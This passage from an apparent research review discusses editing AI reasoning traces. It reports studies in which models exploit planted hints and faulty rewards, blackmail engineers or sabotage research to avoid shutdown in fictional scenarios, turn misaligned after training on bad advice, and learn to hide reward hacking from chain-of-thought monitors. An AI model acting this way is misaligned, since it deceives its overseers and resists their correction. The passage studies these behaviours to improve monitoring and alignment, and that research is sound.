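| Qwen3-8B | 81.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 | −11% | −9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7 | 64.2 | 65.8 | −11% | −8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9 | 81.2 | 83.5 | −13% | −9% |

Removing all of the rechecks lowered scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points, even though 85% to 95% of them only confirmed an earlier result. The few that reveal an error are evidently worth keeping, and selective suppression seems to keep most of them.

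Qwen3-8B, one of the distilled models that did badly when "wait" was blocked, lost slightly less here than the RL-trained QwQ-32B. This may be because distilled models rely more on changing approach than on rechecking, and blocking words removes both.

Pruning experiments on training data support the same conclusion. *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?* (2025) reports that removing only verification steps from the traces gives the best balance of accuracy and length, while heavy pruning of every kind of step lowers accuracy. *ChainPrune* (2026) combines pruning with preference training and reports 62% fewer invalid reflections, as judged by other models, with accuracy at least as high as before.

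The choice of editor matters for deletions too. Xu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *STOP*, pruned a model's own traces and shortened its output by 19% to 42% while largely preserving accuracy. This changed the model's habits much less than teacher-guided pruning did. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) takes a related approach with models that act over many turns, using the nine-billion-parameter student's own probabilities to choose which steps to delete from a stronger model's traces.

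### Choosing an amount

How much backtracking is useful depends on the length of the problem and how often the student goes wrong. If a solution has $n$ steps and the student gets each one wrong with probability $e$, it will make about $ne$ mistakes. Cai and colleagues used Countdown problems that take three to five operations and Sudoku boards with 30 to 60 empty cells. With an invented error rate of 10%, the student would make fewer than one mistake per Countdown problem and three to six per Sudoku board. Their best settings were somewhat higher but followed the same pattern, with one backtrack for Countdown and five or ten for Sudoku.

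A developer can estimate the need directly by having the student attempt each problem several times:

- **If it always succeeds**, the editor can remove repeated checks and unnecessary changes of approach.
- **If it sometimes fails**, the trace should keep or gain a correction at the step where the student tends to go wrong.
- **If it never succeeds**, a longer search may help, particularly on deep problems where one early mistake ruins everything after it.

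Nobody seems to have tested these three treatments together, and the last has support mainly from puzzles.

The right amount also depends on whether RL follows SFT. If SFT is the final stage, the student may keep any inefficient search it learns from the traces, as the Countdown models did, so the traces should contain little unnecessary backtracking. If RL comes next, there is more reason to include backtracking, because RL can improve a search that the student already attempts. But RL doesn't always correct for too much backtracking, since both Qwen students that started with three backtracks per Countdown trace finished RL with lower scores than those that started with none.

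## Can edited reasoning make a model more honest or better behaved?

The edits described so far are mostly meant to improve accuracy. Developers can also edit text to change what a model reveals about its answers, or what it does when it could gain by cheating. What a model reveals matters for monitoring, in which a person or a second model reads traces to catch misconduct. A monitor can't catch much if the trace leaves out the real reason for an answer.

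Researchers often test whether a reasoning trace is faithful by planting a hint in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model answers A with the hint and B without it, the hint changed its answer, and a faithful trace would mention the hint.

### Teaching a model to mention the hint it followed

Suppose the pens question comes with a remark that a professor thinks the answer is £72. A student that would otherwise reach £24 now writes "18 × 4 = 72" and doesn't mention the professor. An editor could replace this trace with "18 ÷ 3 = 6, and 6 × 4 = 24. But the professor's remark points to £72, so I'll answer £72." The answer is still wrong, but the trace now shows that it came from the professor's remark.

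Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call SFT on such traces verbalisation fine-tuning. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. They sampled the model's reasoning with and without each hint, and the comparison decided what went into the training data:

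- If the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, Claude Sonnet 4 edited the reasoning from the hint-free prompt. It changed as little as possible, but the new trace had to acknowledge the hint and end in the hinted answer.
- If the model switched and did mention the hint, the trace stayed as it was. This almost never happened.
- If the hint made no difference, the training data paired the hinted question with the hint-free reasoning.

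Editing the hint-free reasoning avoids the distortions that a hint often introduces, and small edits limit how much of Claude's ability gets into the data. The only two kinds of hint at this stage were a black square beside the wrong option and a wrong answer inserted as the model's own first response.

The model then went through RL with a deliberately faulty reward. It was rewarded for giving the hinted wrong answer on the 90% of questions that contained hints, and the right answer on the rest. This imitates a reward flaw that the developer hasn't noticed. Five of the seven kinds of hint used in RL were absent from the edited data.

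If a model follows hints in a share $c$ of its responses, and mentions the hint in a share $v$ of those, the rate of undetected exploitation is

$$c\,(1-v)$$

The table gives results for the five kinds of hint that were new at the RL stage. The model in the second row was trained on hint-free reasoning for every question, which teaches it to ignore hints.

| Training before RL | Undetected exploitation before RL (%) | Exploitation that mentions the hint, after RL (%) | Undetected exploitation after RL (%) |
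|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 11 | 88 |
| Training to ignore hints | 2.5 | 1 | 99 |
| Verbalisation fine-tuning | 6 | 94 | 6 |

After RL, all three models followed the hints at least 99% of the time. Verbalisation fine-tuning therefore made the bad behaviour visible but didn't make the model behave better. A developer who compared the models before RL would have preferred the one that ignored hints, which turned out to be the worst choice.

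RL never rewarded the model for mentioning a hint, yet the share of hint-exploiting traces that mentioned the hint rose from 43% to 94%. RL probably makes such traces more common because they lead to the hinted answer more reliably than traces that work through the question. Adding backtracking to the training data before RL works in much the same way.

When the researchers left three kinds of hint out of both stages, undetected exploitation of those hints was 15% with verbalisation fine-tuning and 63% without it. The effect of the fine-tuning therefore carried over to the omitted hints, though less completely. However, all the hints were fairly similar, and the model that judged the traces knew which hint to look for.

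The 94% figure is weak evidence that the model can tell when a hint has influenced it. By the end of RL nearly every answer followed a hint, so a model that wrote "I notice a hint" every time would get a perfect score. A better measure averages how often the model mentions a hint that mattered and how often it leaves out one that didn't. Guessing gives 50%. The fine-tuned model scored 68% before RL and reached 77% during it, then fell to 57% as it began to mention hints almost every time.

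### Rewriting a trace until another model can predict the answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a stricter test than whether the trace mentions the hint. Let $x_o$ be a question with a hint, $r_o$ the model's trace and $y_o$ its answer. Let $x_c$ be the same question without the hint and $y_c$ the model's answer to that. A second model, the simulator $g$, tries to predict $y_c$, and the trace counts as faithful if it succeeds:

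$$F=\mathbf{1}\left[g(x_o,r_o,y_o,x_c)=y_c\right]$$

In the pens example, "18 × 4 = 72" would lead the simulator to predict, wrongly, that the student would answer 72 without the professor's remark. The edited trace would lead it to predict 24. The test also penalizes false admissions, because a trace that blamed the professor would mislead the simulator if the student would have answered 72 anyway.

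Training runs for up to six rounds, each with these steps:

1. The model answers every question with and without its hint, and the simulator tests each trace.
2. An untrained copy of the model rewrites each trace that fails, stating outright that the hint influenced the answer. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a trace that passes.
3. Training makes the passing traces $r^+$ more likely and the failing traces $r^-$ less likely.

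The loss for one question is

$$-R\,\log p_\theta(r^+,y^+\mid x)\;-\;\lambda R\,\log\big(1-p_\theta(r^-,y^-\mid x)+\epsilon\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is 0.4 and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite. The weight $R$ is higher for traces that make the difference between a right and a wrong prediction. This method doesn't need a stronger editor, and results were about the same when the simulator did the rewriting.

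Hase and Potts score the monitor by the geometric mean of the share of hint-driven answers it catches and the share of other answers it correctly passes. A monitor that caught 12% of cases without any false alarms would score only 35%. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the student, the score rose by about 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 on four other datasets. These are points on the combined score, although Hase and Potts call them accuracy points in the abstract. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor caught 87% of hint-driven answers, up from 12%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. The student's accuracy on the questions usually changed by only one or two points.

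Rewriting was also much faster than RL alone, which sampled eight traces per question and reinforced the ones that passed the same test. The score reached 78% in two hours with rewriting, but took more than ten with RL. On kinds of hint that were not in the training data, rewriting reached 81% and RL levelled off at about 67%. RL lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left it at 133, so a trace doesn't have to be longer to be more informative. The setup favoured RL, because Hase and Potts gave it the kind of simulator that suited it best.

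They also report a gain of 27 points for their method and 5 for verbalisation fine-tuning. The comparison appears to leave out the RL stage, which accounted for more than half the rise in Turpin and colleagues' experiments, so it may understate what verbalisation fine-tuning can do.

The method failed on hints against an answer, such as a comment in the prompt that marks an option as incorrect. With Qwen3-235B as the student, the monitoring score rose from 34% to 72% for ordinary hints but only from 53% to 57% for these dissuading hints. Dissuading hints changed the model's answers nearly as often as ordinary hints did (18% of the time, against 22%), so the student still had many such changes to disclose. It fitted the training examples perfectly but couldn't apply what it had learned to new questions with the same four hints. Hase and Potts suspect the cause is language models' known difficulty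 with negation.

Gains were also small when the second question differed in a more natural way, such as asking about "least" instead of "most". The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points, and on two of the four datasets this was due to more consistent answers from the model rather than more informative traces. Training on hints didn't carry over to these questions either.

In another experiment, Hase and Potts put the hint only in the second question, so the model had to describe in advance how a hint would affect it and could only guess which hint to discuss. This kind of training seems to work when the influence is visible in the prompt, but many influences a monitor would want to know about don't appear there.

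### Does an admission give the real reason?

In one example from Hase and Potts's data, a user asks whether it was wrong for a woman to eat her husband's last doughnut and says they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b called the act minor and answered no. After training, it reasoned that the act was unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and still answered no.

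The new trace correctly implies that the model would answer "yes" without the user's opinion, but this doesn't show that the original model secretly reached "yes" and then deferred. The user's remark may have made the doughnut seem trivial from the start, and training may have taught the model a new procedure of working out an answer and then overriding it. In that case, the trace would be faithful to the trained model but wouldn't explain why the original model answered as it did. Either outcome is useful for monitoring, but the difference matters for understanding a model's motives. The simulator can't detect this difference because both explanations predict the same answer without the user's opinion.

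The edits in verbalisation fine-tuning have the same limitation. Claude's information covers the hint and the change in the answer, but nobody knows how the hint had its effect. Claude is still prompted to explain why the hint influences the answer, so it has to make up a motive. This is a different kind of rationalisation, because the cause it cites is real.

Even the cause given in an edited trace may sometimes be wrong. Turpin and colleagues sampled traces at a setting that produces varied answers, so some of the answers probably switched by chance. Editing those traces to attribute the switch to the hint would then be inaccurate, because the hint had no effect. Hase and Potts found that two samples from gpt-oss-120b on the same hint-free question disagreed 4% of the time.

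After RL, Turpin and colleagues' model also wrote admissions on questions without a hint. On an economics question, it wrote that its data indicated the correct answer. On another, it wrote that it was biased towards one of the first options it had considered. The researchers leave open whether this second admission was invented or was a true report of a preference for early options. The admissions also became less useful during RL. Early on, the model often gave both the hinted answer and the one it would otherwise have chosen, but later it mostly just wrote that there was a hint.

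Another risk is that on harder tasks, where cheating takes planning, a model that has learned to discuss cheats in its reasoning may find some it would otherwise have missed. The hints in these experiments, by contrast, are simple enough to exploit without any written reasoning.

### Training on the reasons for good behaviour

Developers can also edit training text specifically to improve a model's conduct. The choice of SFT data may matter a great deal for this, since Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT, not from later RL. The team warns that this may not hold for other models.

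*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded when its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4. Their main measure is the average rate of misconduct in three such scenarios, where the model has a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

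| Training data | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, keeping only good behaviour | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, answered under added instructions | about 3 |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | about 1 |
| The same advice, without the final rewrite | 19 |

The second row shows the result of ordinary filtering. Claude responded to about 10,000 invented dilemmas, and a judge model kept the responses that didn't take the unethical option. Although every example showed the desired behaviour, the misconduct rate fell by only seven percentage points.

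For the third row, the researchers added instructions to the prompt while Claude wrote its responses, then removed them before training. The best version asked Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about uncertainty and oppose deception. The responses then contained more explicit discussion of ethics. No one edited the finished text, so this result is about the effect of instructions given during writing, not of later rewriting.

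This result is surprising, because removing an answer from the prompt before training can do great harm. Removing an instruction is probably different because the same instruction applies to every question. A student can learn "be open about uncertainty" as a habit, which it can't do with hidden answers that change from question to question.

In the advice dataset, a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Claude drafted each request, revised it to sound more natural, and answered it under added instructions. It then reviewed the exchange alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, and rewrote the response to fit the constitution better. Leaving out this final rewrite raised misconduct to 19%, close to the untrained model's 22%, while leaving out the revision of the requests raised it to only 2%.

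Two things about the final rewrite are surprising. The editor, Claude Sonnet 4, was no more capable than the student, though it was given the constitution. The unrewritten advice had also been produced under added instructions, which had little effect here but were enough to bring misconduct down to 3% in the other dataset. Kutasov and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The researchers conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Their results fit that conclusion but don't separate the effect of reasons from the effect of actions, because the added instructions and the rewrites could also change what the assistant does. For example, an assistant told to operate openly may report a problem to its managers as well as explain why sabotage is wrong. A cleaner test would keep the actions the same and remove only the explanations.

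These datasets also consist of visible responses, written with Claude's separate thinking turned off. The "reasoning" in this study is therefore the explanation a user would read, and the results may not carry over to edits of the private thinking a model writes before it responds.

The advice data probably improved the model's behavior beyond the test itself. A set of invented dilemmas also brought misconduct down to about 1%, but it contained 85 million tokens. The advice data contained only three million and was much less like the test scenarios, yet training on it gave better results on a broader assessment of alignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never committed blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

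Better behavior doesn't show that a model acts for the reasons it gives. In one transcript recorded after the advice training, the model considers five options, rejects blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles and accepts the shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test whether this reasoning determined the choice. In related experiments, they found that models, even Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

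### Correcting harmful answers instead of deleting them

A developer who finds harmful examples in a dataset can discard or repair them, just as with wrong answers. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compares the two options using emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful text makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. The experiment edits answers, not reasoning traces, but it has unusually good controls.

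Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and the same number of harmless conversations. As a result, 28.5% of the model's answers to a set of unrelated open-ended questions were misaligned. Epifano then either deleted a random share of the bad advice or had a small Gemini model replace it with good advice on the same questions.

| Share of bad advice treated | Misaligned answers after deletion (%) | Misaligned answers after correction (%) |
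|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4 | 24.8 |
| 25% | 26.8 | 19.5 |
| 50% | 26.3 | 14.1 |

Each figure is an average over three training runs. The difference at 10% could be due to chance, but the differences at 25% and 50% are less likely to be. The ordering was the same with a second model and with a dataset of risky financial advice.

Part of the gap arises because every run had the same number of training steps, so after deletion the remaining bad advice came up more often. Deleting a quarter of the bad advice reduced the number of bad examples in training by only about 14%. But this can't explain the whole gap, because deleting half the bad advice exposed the model to fewer bad examples than correcting a quarter of it did, yet left more misaligned answers (26.3% against 19.5%).

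The content of the replacement seems to matter. When Epifano had the bad advice reworded with its errors intact, the rate was 29.6%, no better than before. But the good answers may not need to address the same questions as the bad advice. Deleting a quarter of the bad advice and adding good answers to new medical questions gave 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion and correction. In a model that was already misaligned, a short round of training on corrections lowered the rate from 28.5% to 2.4%. Good answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5%, and ordinary chat data to 14.9%.

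Epifano found that telling the editor to write as a careful, harm-avoiding assistant had no measurable benefit over a neutral instruction. Instructions about ethics helped a lot in the Claude results, but Epifano used questions about subjects such as bicycles and pets, which give a writer little opportunity to explain ethical principles.

### When training hides misconduct

Training that penalises what a trace reveals can make a model reveal less, whereas the methods above reward it for revealing more. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning reward through a shortcut the developer didn't intend) reached the model's written reasoning. The run used an RL penalty rather than edited training data.

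*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report as finding that words related to hacking became 61% rarer during training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. A monitor that only counted hacking-related words would have recorded a large improvement. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number it did mention would have fallen from about 89 to 80.

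In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. Turpin and colleagues warn of a similar danger with verbalisation fine-tuning. If a developer uses the model's admissions to catch cheating and then trains against them, the model may learn to stop admitting it.

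Edited data can probably also teach a model not to mention what influenced its answer. Turpin and colleagues trained a model to ignore hints by pairing hinted questions with hint-free reasoning. After RL, it mentioned 1% of the hints it followed, compared with 11% for the model without this training. Some pipelines for answer-conditioned traces, such as the one in *SkillFactory*, discard any trace that mentions the hint. A student trained on the remaining traces sees many examples of reasoning that conceals its source, and it would be worth testing whether such students later conceal other influences.

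### Traits that pass through a filter

An editor may also pass on traits that nobody can see in the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, but a student model trained on the numbers still developed a stronger preference for owls. Similarly, when a misaligned teacher wrote reasoning traces for maths problems, students trained on them became misaligned even though the researchers had filtered out wrong and visibly misaligned solutions.

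The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A proof in the paper helps explain this. If the teacher and student start from the same parameters and the teacher then changes slightly, training the student a small step towards imitating the teacher's output, on any subject, tends to move the student in the same direction. The signal is in patterns specific to that set of parameters, so a different model can't pick it up and a filter based on meaning can't remove it.

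For editing, the risk should be greatest when the editor is a further-trained relative of the student. Self-editing is close to this case, but an unmodified copy of the student, like the one Hase and Potts use, has no new trait to pass on. A small edit should also carry less of the signal than a full rewrite because the editor writes fewer of the tokens, though the experiments with numbers and maths solutions didn't test this.

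Using an editor from another model family avoids this route, and it may also remove traits that the data already carries. Epifano cites preliminary work by Engels and Nanda (2026) on three traits that a Gemini model had acquired through SFT. Dropping the prompts associated with a trait had almost no effect, but keeping those prompts and replacing the responses with another teacher's removed two of the three traits.
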